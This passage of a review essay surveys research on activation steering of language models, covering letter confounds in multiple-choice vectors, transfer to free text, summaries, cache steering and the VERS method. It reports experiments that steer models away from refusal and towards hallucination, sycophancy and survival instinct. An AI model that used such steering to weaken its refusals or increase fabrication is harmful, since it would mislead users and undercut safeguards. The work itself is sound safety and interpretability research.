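The letter effect was larger under all five new keys. A developer who tested only with the original key would see 4.63 and could not know this.

The unsteered models averaged only 47% to 51% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing, so perhaps they couldn't use the new keys. Gao and colleagues checked this in a larger experiment that also varied the symbols and the order of the options. They kept only the 309 pairs that a model had classified correctly under all six keys. The letter effect was still 1.46, which was 0.43 larger than the meaning effect.

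The larger experiment also showed that, in all four models, the letter itself mattered more than its place in the list. When the researchers replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z, or with 1, 2 and 3, the effect moved to the corresponding symbol but shrank. In Mistral, it fell from 4.68 with the original letters to 0.97 with the new letters and 0.32 with the numbers. Qwen was the only model with a larger meaning effect than letter effect, by 0.65.

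### Where the letter effect comes from

The fixed key is the likely culprit. Suppose each activation difference is the sum of a behaviour part b and a letter part ℓ, plus noise. If the target always has the same letter, averaging removes the noise but leaves

v = b + ℓ

Removing ℓ requires varying the letters, so Gao and colleagues built a second vector by averaging over all six keys and scaling the result to the original length. The letter effect shrank relative to the meaning effect in all four models, and in Llama and Gemma the meaning effect became the larger of the two. The gain fell from 4.62 to 1.26 under the original key, but rose from 2.85 to 3.91 when the models had to answer with words instead of letters. A developer who chose between the two vectors by their score on the original key would therefore have picked the worse one for answers in words.

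Gao and colleagues also located the part of the original vector responsible for the letter effect. Adding the vector v at a small strength α changes the gap between two letters' logits by approximately α g · v, where g is the gradient of that gap, the direction in activation space that widens it fastest. They collected these gradients from many prompts and found 4 to 16 directions per model that captured most of them. They then split the vector into a part within those directions and a remainder at right angles to them. The first part had 15.4% of the vector's squared length and kept 96.3% of the letter effect, while the remainder, with the other 84.6%, kept 1.0%.

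The result for the remainder is not very surprising, because a vector at right angles to the gradients can hardly change the letters' scores, whatever it represents. The comparison with random vectors is more informative. The first part had a letter effect of 0.207 on a probability scale, while random vectors of the same length in the same few directions had an effect of 0.009, so the averaging had picked out a specific letter preference. These measurements cover only answer letters, so the remainder could still change how the model writes prose.

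The letter problem also depends on where in the model researchers take and add the vector. Gao and colleagues found that the letter effect was smaller than the meaning effect halfway through the models, but larger at the three later depths they tried. Their main experiment steers about three quarters of the way through, while most CAA work steers at earlier layers. Panickssery and colleagues got the largest effects around layer 13 of 32 in the smaller Llama 2, and Raj found the best layers between 35% and 52% of the way through in three of four models. The NormBank figures therefore probably overstate the problem for vectors at the usual depth.

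### Where meaning won

The same test gave mixed results on other tasks. In MNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Averaged across models, the letter effect was larger under all five new keys, but for Qwen the meaning effect was larger under all five. On Social Chemistry 101, which labels actions bad, ok or good, the four-model average showed a larger meaning effect under every new key. That experiment used middle layers in three of the four models, and a different strength, so the result may be due to the layer rather than the task. On NormBank, an ITI-style intervention followed the letter in the three models where it had produced any gain.

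The most important exception is the standard CAA data. Panickssery and colleagues noticed that activations at the answer token always separate by letter, and that from about a third of the way through the model's layers they also separate by behaviour. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) note in *Sweep Less, Steer More* that Panickssery and colleagues' question sets put the target answer under A as often as under B. The letter difference is therefore positive in half the examples and negative in the other half, so it cancels in the average. When Gao and colleagues swapped the letters on the published hallucination and refusal questions, the vectors kept 94% to 110% of their effect.

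Letter-following is a serious but easily avoided flaw in vectors built with one fixed answer key. It doesn't explain why a standard CAA vector would work on multiple-choice questions but fail in prose.

*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes another reason why a gain may not reflect the named concept. Models usually give correct answers more probability than wrong ones, so a vector built by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones may capture which answer the model already favours rather than which is correct. The paper defines a basin as all the continuations that lead to the same answer, and the basin's mass as their total probability. It hypothesises that adding such a vector mainly helps whichever answer starts with more mass.

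One study tested a single fixed vector, built to favour correct answers, in Gemma 3 4B on questions about social bias and safety. The vector favoured whichever answer the model already gave more probability, even when that answer was wrong. Scores were averaged over different orders of the options, so a preference for a letter is an unlikely explanation. The vector's direction also depended on the questions used to build it. On questions where the model preferred the wrong answer, the same subtraction of wrong from correct gave a vector pointing nearly the opposite way.

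It isn't clear how general this is. Im and Li found almost the reverse in Llama 2. Adding CAA's vector made the target answer less likely on questions where the model already preferred that answer. The two teams used different models and built their vectors differently.

### The same vectors in free text

Gao and colleagues then tested the published CAA vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy on open questions in Llama 2 7B and 13B. They steered at strengths of −2, 0 and +2, compared with −1, 0 and +1 in multiple choice, and stopped each reply at 100 tokens. Three judge models rated all 918 replies from 0 to 10, and the researchers used the median.

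In prose, adding each behaviour's vector raised hallucination by 1.60 points and sycophancy by 1.11, averaged over the two models. Refusal changed by −0.13 (95% interval −0.54 to 0.18). In multiple choice, the hallucination and refusal vectors both raised the log-odds by about 3.3, while the sycophancy vector lowered them by 0.48. A developer who chose vectors by their multiple-choice results would have been right to keep the hallucination vector, but would have discarded the sycophancy vector, which worked in prose, and kept the refusal vector, which had no clear effect there.

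Judging errors are unlikely to explain this. Two people rated 180 of the replies without knowing the model, the steering strength or the judges' scores. One of the researchers, equally blinded, settled the 17 cases where their ratings differed by three points or more. The judges' median score correlated at 0.93 with the final human ratings, and the correlation was lowest for refusal, at 0.88. The judges' scores and the human ratings agreed on the direction of 10 of the 12 steering effects in this sample.

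However, the averages combine very different results from the two models. Hallucination rose by 2.72 points in the 13B model but by only 0.29 in the 7B model, where the interval runs from −0.65 to 1.24. Sycophancy rose by 1.74 points in the 7B model and by 0.49 in the 13B model, where the interval just includes zero. No behaviour clearly increased in free text in both models.

The 13B results also provide the clearest evidence that the size of a multiple-choice gain poorly predicts the gain in free text. The multiple-choice gains for hallucination and refusal were almost identical, at 3.81 and 3.76, but in free text the hallucination vector added 2.72 points and the refusal vector added 0.10.

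### Careful selection doesn't close the gap

Raj's experiment makes it harder to blame these failures on carelessly chosen settings. Raj chose the layer and strength on one set of questions, within the limit on lost accuracy, then tested those settings unchanged on another set. The experiment covers seven behaviours in four models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B).

This produced 109 different non-zero settings. The gains on the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.945, and the average gain fell only from 12.5 to 12.4 percentage points. Random vectors of the same length and vectors built from shuffled labels had almost no effect. The hallucination vectors also transferred to TruthfulQA without further tuning, shifting answers to 150 two-option questions in the intended direction in seven of eight conditions.

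So the gains are real and reproducible within multiple choice. Raj next tested the same frozen interventions on free text, with 24 open prompts for each of three behaviours. A judge model rated each reply from 0 to 4, with the source model and condition hidden.

Raj's steering changed sycophancy as intended, with average ratings of 1.35 with the vector subtracted, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with the vector added. For refusal, subtracting the vector lowered the rating from 2.62 to 2.25, but adding it also lowered the rating slightly, to 2.51. Both adding and subtracting the vector raised the hallucination rating from 1.86 to about 2.08.

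A simple calculation helps to interpret these numbers. Let e₊ be the change in rating from adding the vector and e₋ the change from subtracting it. Then

(e₊ − e₋) / 2

is the part of the effect that reverses with the sign, as a controllable behaviour should, and (e₊ + e₋) / 2 is the part that doesn't. For sycophancy the reversing part is 0.71. For refusal it is 0.13, and for hallucination zero. The hallucination vector seems to have made the models less accurate in general without controlling how much they made up. Raj chose the positive and negative strengths separately, so this is only a rough split.

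When a reply reached 2,056 tokens without ending, Raj ran it again with a limit of 4,096. If it still didn't end, Raj dropped the prompt's whole triplet of replies (vector subtracted, unsteered, vector added) so that the comparisons stayed paired. This removed 12 of the 288 triplets, all from Llama 3.1. Seven came from steering away from refusal and five from steering towards hallucination.

Each condition had only 24 prompts, so twelve failures in 288 can be a large share of one condition. Llama 3.1 failed to finish on 29% of prompts when steered away from refusal and on 21% when steered towards hallucination. A test that scores only one letter can't detect these failures. The ratings above also leave them out, so they make steering look better than it would to a user waiting for an answer.

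Multiple-choice checks can miss side effects too. Raj's limit on lost accuracy, three percentage points for these settings, applied to three multiple-choice benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems for which the model writes out a solution, the same interventions cut accuracy by 10.2 points on average, more than three times the limit. The test had only 64 questions, and just 14 of the 56 settings showed a loss clearly larger than chance, so the average is more reliable than any single result.

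### Comparing the two studies

| Behaviour | Gao and colleagues, change in multiple-choice log-odds (7B / 13B) | Gao and colleagues, change in free-text rating, 0–10 (7B / 13B) | Raj, free-text rating, 0–4 (subtracted / unsteered / added) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | −0.29 / −0.66 | 1.74 / 0.49 | 1.35 / 2.29 / 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.80 / 3.76 | −0.36 / 0.10 | 2.25 / 2.62 / 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.82 / 3.81 | 0.29 / 2.72 | 2.08 / 1.86 / 2.08 |

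The two studies share only one model, Llama 2 7B. Gao and colleagues used the original CAA vectors at a fixed strength and cut replies off after about a paragraph. Raj built new vectors, limited the damage to other abilities, and allowed longer replies. Raj's judge also used a different scale, and nobody compared its ratings with human ratings. The agreement between the studies is therefore stronger evidence than any exact figure.

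The two studies agree about sycophancy. Adding the vector raised the rating by 11% of the scale in one and 12% in the other, though they used such different strengths and rubrics that the closeness is partly luck. Oddly, sycophancy had the weakest multiple-choice result but carried over best to prose, a pattern Panickssery and colleagues had also seen in 2023. Perhaps this is because the multiple-choice questions measure something narrower. Many of them give the user's biography and then ask the model to agree or disagree with a claim, while sycophancy in prose includes praise, tone and what the reply leaves out.

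Both studies also found that adding the refusal vector doesn't increase refusal in prose. Raj's unsteered average of 2.62 out of 4 left room for an increase, so a ceiling can't be the whole explanation. Another possible explanation is that a prose reply can both refuse and comply, while a two-option question forces a choice between them. In one of Raj's examples, someone asks how to avoid paying taxes. Llama 3.1, steered away from refusal, first declines to help, then lists deductions and tax-efficient investments. Raj picked the example for its contrast, so it isn't typical.

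The two studies' results on hallucination mostly agree when compared model by model. Gao and colleagues found a clear rise in the 13B model, while Raj, who found no control over hallucination, didn't test that model. Neither study found a clear effect in the 7B model that both tested. Larger models may respond better to this vector, but one 13B model isn't enough to establish that. Reply length could also matter, since a longer reply gives a disrupted model more chances to state something false.

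### Building a vector without an answer letter

The vectors in both free-text tests came from multiple-choice questions. Vectors built from prose might do better, but it is hard to decide where to record the activations. CAA's paired questions differ only in the answer letter, whereas two written replies differ in wording and length from the first few words on, so their tokens don't pair up. Most of those tokens have little to do with the behaviour, and no single one contains the answer.

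Hundia and colleagues compared three ways to avoid this problem, for five behaviours in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. They instructed each model to show a behaviour or its opposite, and used 128 pairs of contrasting replies per behaviour to build vectors. The first method averaged activations over all the tokens of the reply, the second used the last token of the reply, and the third used the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For the third method, they left the instruction in the prompt because nothing else distinguished the two versions.

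They wanted to know whether a cheap measure could replace the usual search for the best layer. The measure, d′, comes from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. It places every training activation on the line through the two group averages, giving each a position κ, and computes

d′ = |mean(κ⁺) − mean(κ⁻)| / √(½(var(κ⁺) + var(κ⁻)))

A high d′ means that examples with and without the behaviour lie far apart compared with the spread within each group. Searching 22 layers at five strengths takes 110 steered runs. Searching only the layer with the highest d′ takes five, and searching the top three takes 15.

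In multiple choice, the top layer recovered a median of 83% of the best possible improvement, and the top three recovered 97%. The table gives the results for free text. Its first column of figures shows the average of the best steered scores that Hundia and colleagues report for all 15 combinations of model and behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average without steering is 0.35.

| Source of the activations | Best score, average | Improvement recovered, top layer | Improvement recovered, top three layers |
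|---|---|---|---|
| All reply tokens, averaged | 0.89 | 89% | 100% |
| Last prompt token | 0.95 | 80% | 99% |
| Last reply token | 0.71 | 33% | 90% |

Averaging over the reply makes it easiest to find a good layer, while the last prompt token gives slightly stronger steering once the researcher has found one. The difference can be large for a single behaviour, such as survival instinct in Qwen, where the best score was 0.45 with the averaged reply and 0.99 with the last prompt token. The end of the reply was a poor source both for finding a good layer and for steering strength.

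Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, reached a similar result with other targets. They steered three models to mention a topic such as coffee, adopt a style, refuse, or give readable but wrong answers. A reply counted as a success only if it showed the target and was readable. Vectors from the last token of a prompt containing the instruction succeeded 47.6% of the time on average. Vectors averaged over a finished answer succeeded 19.8% of the time, even though the answer itself showed the target behaviour.

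They infer that the best activations for steering come from the point where the model is about to produce the behaviour. They tested this on tasks with a one-word answer, such as giving the opposite of "big", and vectors taken just before the answer steered far better than vectors from text that included it. The difference between these two points is less clear in longer replies, because a sentence in the middle of a cheerful paragraph will probably be followed by another cheerful one. That would explain why averaging over a whole reply worked reasonably well for Hundia and colleagues, while using the final token did not.

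It would also explain the NormBank result. Gao and colleagues took their vector just before the answer, where the model is about to produce a letter. Taking a vector from that position makes it effective for prose, but in a multiple-choice prompt with a fixed key, it ties the vector to the answer letters.

Activations from this point also contain material unrelated to the target, such as the user's last question and the opening words of the reply. Ye and colleagues removed it by running the same closing words without the target instruction and examples, then subtracting the resulting activations. For simple averaged vectors in Gemma, the success rate was 86.3% with this method, compared with 60.1% with an ordinary contrast. They report the best score over a grid of layers and strengths, so a developer who must choose one setting in advance should expect a lower score.

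These results are encouraging for steering in prose, at least in single replies. They suggest that some of the failures in free text come from how researchers built the vectors rather than from a limit on steering itself. But Hundia and colleagues chose steering strengths for their effect on the behaviour, with fluency as the only constraint. Unlike Raj, they didn't protect other abilities, so the high scores may have come with losses in those abilities that nobody has measured.

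The fluency check was needed to keep broken replies from counting as successes. At a strength of 10, Gemma answered a question about changing its writing style by repeating "What's gonna make it even better?" over and over. The judge rated this reply 3 for willingness to accept correction, on a scale from −5 to 5, and zero for fluency. Hundia and colleagues therefore excluded any combination of layer and strength at which more than 3 of 32 replies fell below the minimum fluency rating.

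Hundia and colleagues found that an activation's position κ predicted whether steering had worked on a particular question better in multiple choice than in free text. They measured this with a correlation that is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for chance. In multiple choice, it was at least 0.92 for myopia, corrigibility and hallucination, whose training examples were well separated, and much lower for survival instinct and sycophancy. In free text, it was near chance for most behaviours, even when the training examples were further apart than they had ever been in multiple choice. A developer can use d′ to choose a layer for free text, but still has to score each reply to see whether steering worked.

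## Does steering hold through one long output?

A steered reply can go wrong in three ways as it gets longer. The effect may fade, so a report that starts out cheerful is neutral by its last page. Small disturbances may add up until the text repeats itself or becomes incoherent. Or the behaviour may last to the end while something else gets worse, such as the accuracy of a summary or of the answer to a maths problem.

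A single score for a whole reply doesn't show whether steering held throughout. A middling rating for cheerfulness could come from a reply that was cheerful for half its length or mildly cheerful throughout. Testers need to score the behaviour and the quality separately at several points in the reply. They also need the same scores for the unsteered model, because its replies also lose coherence as they get longer. Few experiments do all of this.

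### How small risks add up

At the risk used earlier, one serious error per 1,000 tokens, a 1,000-token answer has no serious errors 37% of the time and a 5-token answer has none 99.5% of the time. A tester reading 5-token answers would see about one failure in 200 and might well attribute it to chance. For 99% of the 1,000-token answers to have no serious errors, the risk per token would have to be about a hundred times lower, or 1 in 100,000.

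Those figures assume that errors are independent and that a derailed answer never recovers. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) presents a model without the first assumption. In this model, an output can contain only a limited amount of error, so the further a text has already drifted, the fewer next tokens would keep it acceptable. If the chance of an intact answer is written as e⁻ˣ, accumulated drift increases x. In the example, x is about 1 for 1,000 tokens, which gives a 37% chance. If drift adds another 1, the chance drops to e⁻², or 14%.

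If a derailed text can recover, the share of it that is off track levels off as the text gets longer. For example, with a 0.1% chance per token of derailing and a 1% chance per token of recovering, about 9% of a very long text would be off track (0.1/1.1).

Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model continue a sea story from its own last ten passages. A judge model called a passage degenerate if it was incoherent, left the story, or slipped into the manner of a chatbot. When all ten earlier passages were clean, 82% of the next passages were clean too. When all ten were degenerate, only 28% of the next passages were clean. In this experiment, the risk depended heavily on the preceding text, but the model could still recover from the worst starting point. A developer therefore can't calculate the risk in a long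 output by multiplying probabilities from a short test.

### What the cache carries forward

Steering affects later tokens through the text and through the key-value cache. In a 32-layer model with a vector added after layer 13, steering changes the cached keys and values of the last 19 layers but, for a given text, not those of the first 13. When a later token attends to the changed entries at layer 14, some of the effect enters its own entries from layer 15 upwards, where the next token can attend to them. Each such step moves the effect up at least one layer, so it can pass from token to token through the cache at most 19 times.

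Attention also averages what it reads. A head's output is a weighted sum of the earlier tokens' value vectors,

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … , with the weights a adding up to 1

If steering shifts the value vector of every token in the reply by δ, the attention output shifts by δ times the share of attention that goes to the reply. That share tends to grow as the reply gets longer, but it can't exceed 1. This suggests that steering's effect through the cache should build up early and then level off, though this rough estimate ignores changes to the keys and any amplification between layers. The effect through the generated text has no such limit, because an odd word enters the model again at the bottom layer and passes through all 32 layers. Damage that keeps growing over thousands of tokens is therefore more likely to come through the text.

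*LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) found a build-up of this kind rather than fading. The researchers steered a model with different vectors and trained a classifier to tell which vector had produced a text. The classifier did little better than guessing on the earliest tokens, but on later ones it was nearly as accurate as a majority vote over the whole text. The text's activations also became more similar to the steering vector as the text went on. However, a later token's activation draws on more text, so both measures could rise even if every sentence showed the behaviour equally strongly.

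Belitsky and colleagues designed cache steering to avoid renewing the push at every token. They run the model on the prompt, then change the stored key K and value V of one token at the end of it, in every layer:

K′ = K + cₖSₖ

V′ = V + cᵥSᵥ

The steering vectors Sₖ and Sᵥ are average differences between a set of prompts containing examples with worked reasoning and a set giving only the answers. The coefficients cₖ and cᵥ set their strengths. Stored vectors don't pass through the layers again, so an edit in one layer can't amplify the edit in the next. The entries stored for later tokens still carry some information from the edited entry, so the effect spreads, but the program adds nothing further to it.

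Belitsky and colleagues compared cache steering with CAA in six models of up to 8 billion parameters, on four sets of reasoning questions. Cache steering was more accurate in 19 of the 24 combinations. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, it was more accurate in only three of the six models, and two Llama models were slightly less accurate with it than without steering (67.2% against 68.5%, and 75.8% against 76.3%). Average reply lengths rose from 74–160 tokens to 225–329 tokens.

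Editing one token can change how a model writes for a few hundred tokens. It may do this mainly by changing the opening sentence, after which the model carries on in the same style. The averages cover whole replies, so they don't show whether the effect changes within a reply, and 300 tokens is too short to show whether one edited token still matters among thousands.

Steering too hard is still a danger with a single edit. *Knowledge Packs* (2026), which describes a way to steer by changing only cached values, reports a "coherence cliff" as steering strength increases. The cliff occurred at a different strength in each of the two models tested, so a developer would have to find it separately for each model.

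### Steered summaries

Ordinary steering adds the vector at every token, and the damage it does in longer text depends mostly on its strength. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered thirteen models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters as they summarised messenger chats (SAMSum), news articles (NEWTS) and scientific papers averaging about 6,000 tokens. The summaries had limits of 50, 150 and 300 tokens. Braun and colleagues built vectors for sentiment, readability, toxicity and topic, mostly from 100 pairs of short texts that differed mainly in the target property.

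The vectors controlled sentiment, readability and topic in models of every size tested. Toxicity barely changed until the strength passed about 2, and by then the models were often repeating toxic words instead of summarising. Braun and colleagues think safety training is the likely reason.

The next table shows the drawbacks of steering for readability. A judge model rated 250 summaries at each strength from 0 to 1. Positive strengths should make the language simpler.

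| Strength | Simplicity | Faithfulness to the source | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

At a strength of 0.5, the summaries were simpler with almost no loss of quality. Raising the strength from 1 to 2 halved their fluency without making them any simpler. The useful range is narrow, and a test that scored only simplicity would do little to reveal the problem at 2, because the simplicity score is still higher there than without steering.

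As steering strength increased, the summaries got worse in two stages. First, the models invented facts that suited the target, especially when steered for sentiment. One news article covered criticism of the airline Finnair, which had wrongly claimed not to fly over Ukraine. The smallest Llama model reported the criticism when unsteered, but when steered towards positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, it wrote that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". This invented praise would count as a success if the summary were scored only on sentiment. At higher strengths, the models began to repeat words associated with the vector. Larger models could be steered more strongly before either problem appeared.

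Prompting damaged text quality much less than steering did. When Braun and colleagues added a phrase to the instruction, such as a request to emphasise positive outcomes, quality hardly changed. But in small models, prompting also had a weaker effect on the output than steering. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, the smallest Llama model's news summaries averaged −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with a positive one. With steering alone, they averaged 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. In larger models, prompting and steering were about equally effective.

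Steering did better here than in AxBench, where prompting easily beat it. The tasks may explain the difference, since tone and reading level are properties of the whole summary, while AxBench tested steering toward a specific and often narrow concept.

Combining a prompt with steering worked best. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, a prompt plus steering at a strength of 0.5 shifted sentiment about as much as steering alone did at 1.5. A developer can therefore use a steering strength low enough to keep the text sound.

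Braun and colleagues also tried skipping any token whose activation, before steering, already lay further along the vector than the average positive training example. This reduced the damage but also weakened the effect. They suggest that steering at earlier tokens had sometimes already pushed the context far enough. That would be accumulation, but steering less overall could also explain the result.

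The experiment doesn't show whether damage grows with length, because each score covers a whole summary and each of the three length limits applies to a different kind of source. Other evidence on repeated steering is mixed. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), a study of verb tense and aspect, found mostly small increases in perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. But quality collapsed in one setting, when aspect was steered in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's free writing. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* cites a finding by Brumley and colleagues (2024) that vectors built from in-context examples made text less fluent when applied over several steps.

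*Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026), on writing medical reports, attributes the problem to the fixed vector, because the program keeps adding the same push even when the report has drifted away from the text used in training. The paper instead uses a small network to compute a new push from each activation. This fits the application view, but the network changes the push's direction as well as its timing.

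### Thousands of passages

The longest test comes from an art installation. Wei and colleagues had their Llama model retell Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon* without end, feeding it its own recent passages. One of the team, a literary artist, had rated every paragraph of the novella from 0 (calm) to 12 (hurricane), and the model's story was supposed to follow the same rise and fall. Runs lasted from 32 to 8,464 passages of up to 150 tokens each, so the longest run was roughly a million tokens.

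They chose the layers and strengths on single continuations, as a developer relying on short tests would. A judge model rated coherence from 1 to 5, and the eight chosen settings averaged 3.5, compared with 4.9 for Conrad's own prose. "Static" steering used whichever setting had come closest to the target intensity in the short test. "Adaptive" steering wrote a candidate passage with each setting and kept the one that a probe scored closest to the target. In the table, the correlations cover all run lengths, and the degenerate shares cover only the runs of 529 passages.

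| Method | Correlation with the target intensity | Degenerate passages |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | Did not follow the target | 50% |
| Prompt stating the intensity | 0.36 | 44% |
| Static steering | 0.80 | 65% |
| Adaptive steering | 0.96 | 58% |

The effect did not fade in longer runs. The correlation for static steering varied by only about 0.02 between runs, although the longest had more than 250 times as many passages as the shortest. The adaptive figure is partly circular because the same probe chose and scored the passages. The artist therefore rated a shuffled sample without seeing the targets. Those ratings correlated with the target at 0.88 for adaptive steering and 0.29 for prompting.

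Half the passages were degenerate even without steering, so most of the degeneration came from a small model continuing from its own output. Static steering raised that share by 15 percentage points. The coherence check on single continuations detected little of this.

Wei and colleagues then trained another probe to detect degenerate passages and rejected the candidates it flagged. With a context of 100 passages, this cut the share of degenerate passages by a factor of two to three, and the benefit lasted to the end of the longest runs. But in the runs of 529 passages, filtering lowered the correlation with the target from 0.96 to 0.79. The intensity probe had sometimes scored passages that wandered off the story as calm, so part of the apparent control had come from degenerate text. Constantly steering away from degeneration did no better than not intervening.

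In these results, control lasted but the text was worse. They are weaker evidence about the cache, because each new passage starts from the text of the earlier ones and the program presumably recomputes their keys and values.

### Steering only at paragraph breaks

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) tested the cache directly and intervened far less often. Reasoning models often stop to check their work, opening a paragraph with "Wait" or "Hmm". VERS adds a vector that makes the model continue with the solution instead, but only at paragraph breaks in the reasoning, which are about 3% to 5% of tokens.

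Vitenko built the steering vector using two models, one that describes an activation in words and one that turns such a description back into an activation. Vitenko took 35 points in one solution where the model writing it was about to express doubt, and replaced each description's prediction of what came next with a prediction that the solution would continue. The steering vector is the average change this made in the rebuilt activations. At the main setting, the added vector is as long as the activation itself, which is very strong by the standards of ordinary steering.

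On GSM8K, this steering shortened the output of Qwen3-1.7B by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points. Random vectors of the same length, added at the same places, did not shorten the answers in the main tests.

In an earlier test with a nearly identical vector, Vitenko checked whether the steering effect faded within an answer by numbering the paragraphs in answers to 120 questions and counting how many opened with a sign of doubt.

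| Paragraphs | Unsteered | Steered | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| 6–10 | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| 11–20 (range of two groups) | 39.0–40.7% | 0.0–0.3% | 41.5–42.9% |
| 21–30 | 41.6% | 0.5% | 43.0% |
| 31–50 | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

Doubt stayed suppressed to the 50th paragraph. Repetition did not increase as the answer went on, and paragraphs stayed about the same length. The later rows probably come from a harder mix of questions, since steered answers are shorter and fewer of them reach a 31st paragraph. The count also relies on a list of English words, so it would miss any doubt expressed in Chinese. The steered 1.7-billion-parameter model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at competition problems.

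Vitenko's cache test used 789 steered answers to hard questions, 1.93 million tokens in all. The model processed each answer twice with the text held fixed, once with steering and once without. Steering typically made the token right after a steered break almost 800 times as likely. It could affect the other tokens only through the cache. For 99.1% of these, the probability with steering was between 0.8 and 1.2 times the probability without it, and the median ratio was 1.00.

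That is strong evidence that the edits' effects barely spread through the cache. An average answer has about 2,450 tokens, so about 20 would still fall outside that range, though very few changed much. Because the comparison holds the text fixed, it can't detect effects that pass through the text itself. For example, if steering at a break leads the model to skip a check, everything it writes afterwards can be different.

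The losses in accuracy suggest that this happens. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems in five levels of difficulty, accuracy changed by 0.0, −0.8, −1.0, −2.0 and −8.2 percentage points from the easiest level to the hardest. Vitenko tested four Qwen3 models, from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, on 128 competition problems. Accuracy fell by 7.0, 3.2, 5.4 and 5.6 points, from the smallest model to the largest. At half the steering strength, the smallest model's accuracy still fell by 5.6 points.

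The simplest explanation is that hard problems need more checking and the vector removes useful checks along with useless ones. Vitenko considers the results consistent with this explanation but not proof of it. In a sample of the model's ordinary reasoning, only 1.8% of episodes of doubt turned a wrong answer into a right one, while 41% left a right answer unchanged. Most of the others left a wrong answer uncorrected.

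At paragraph breaks, a probe could predict whether a useful check was about to start (AUROC 0.84), but turning off the steering when the probe predicted one preserved no more accuracy than turning it off at random. Vectors built from useful and from useless doubt were almost identical (cosine similarity of at least 0.98). The activations therefore contained some information about which checks mattered, but the steering vector didn't separate useful checks from useless ones.

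Suppressing doubt did less harm when the model already had a stable answer. In a test of mostly school mathematics problems, Vitenko let the model reason until it had given the same answer four times in a row. From that point, continuing normally gave 53.2% accuracy, while continuing with steering gave 53.0% and used 75% less further reasoning. Making the model answer immediately gave 49.4%.

Other ways of shortening reasoning also reduce accuracy. All the methods Vitenko compared on the competition problems, including a ban on words such as "Wait", had lower average accuracy than the unsteered model, though some of the differences could be due to chance. Cai and colleagues' probe-based steering also shortened reasoning but greatly reduced accuracy. On easy problems, simply asking the model to be concise saved nearly as many tokens as VERS (37.0% against 42.9%) and reduced accuracy slightly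 less.

### Steering more often

Vitenko suggests that the edits don't build up because paragraph breaks are so few, and contrasts VERS with *Prompt-Activation Duality* (Kang et al., 2026). According to Vitenko, that study found that editing the activation at every token made the output incoherent after a few turns of conversation. But the study tested several replies in a row, where repetition can also carry over between turns, rather than one long answer. VERS was never run with the same vector at every token.

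The averaging argument gives some support to Vitenko's explanation. When the program edits only one token in a hundred, the edited entries usually receive a small share of attention, so they can't shift a head's output much. If the program edits every token of the reply, that share can approach 1.

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, varied how often they steered. They trained a tiny model, with 3 million parameters, on arithmetic puzzles in which it combines six numbers to reach a target. The model writes out each step and can go back when a path fails. Linear probes predicted whether its final answer would be right, with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of the solution. They then tried to raise the model's accuracy by steering towards "correct" with probe weights, CAA vectors, and vectors optimised directly for correct answers.

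One experiment compared three steering schedules on 512 new puzzles. The first steered once, before the first arithmetic step, and the second steered before every arithmetic step. The third also steered after each result and each return to an earlier state. More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse, and the third schedule produced the largest increases in spoiled answers.

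None of the vectors reliably helped even when used sparingly, so the experiment can't show what continuous steering does with a vector that works. In one test on 256 puzzles, CAA corrected five answers and spoiled four. Repeatedly applying a vector that doesn't help mainly disturbs the model, which would tend to lower the score by itself. The model solves about 71% of puzzles, so it has roughly two and a half times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to fix, and a changed wrong answer will often still be wrong.

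VERS shows that a program can steer dozens of times in one answer without the effect wearing off or damage building up in the cache, but it doesn't show that spacing out the edits was the reason. VERS and the summarisation study also differ in their models, vectors, strengths, target behaviours and total dose. An ordinary vector one tenth as long as the activation, added at 1,000 tokens, amounts to 100 activation lengths. One VERS answer has about 36 paragraph breaks, so steering at each one at full strength amounts to 36.

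Sparse steering can still keep a model from finishing its answers if it is too strong. When Vitenko raised the strength from 1.5 to 2 in the largest model, 39% of its attempts at competition problems hit the token limit. In the smallest model, reversing the vector to encourage doubt, at a strength of 1, raised the share of outputs that hit the limit from less than 1% without steering to 55%.

Steering at paragraph breaks may work for only some behaviours. Text that questions a model's earlier work usually begins at the start of a paragraph, so a program can intervene there. But sentiment and reading level depend on word choices throughout the text, and steering applied at one paragraph break might wear off before the next.

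A direct comparison would use one vector that already works, in one model on one long task, and vary the share of tokens that receive it. Researchers would adjust the strength so that each schedule had the same effect on the behaviour in the first few hundred tokens, then track behaviour and quality to the end. If continuous steering did more damage, Vitenko's method of processing the same text with and without steering could show how much of that damage came through the cache.

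## Does steering hold over many turns of conversation?

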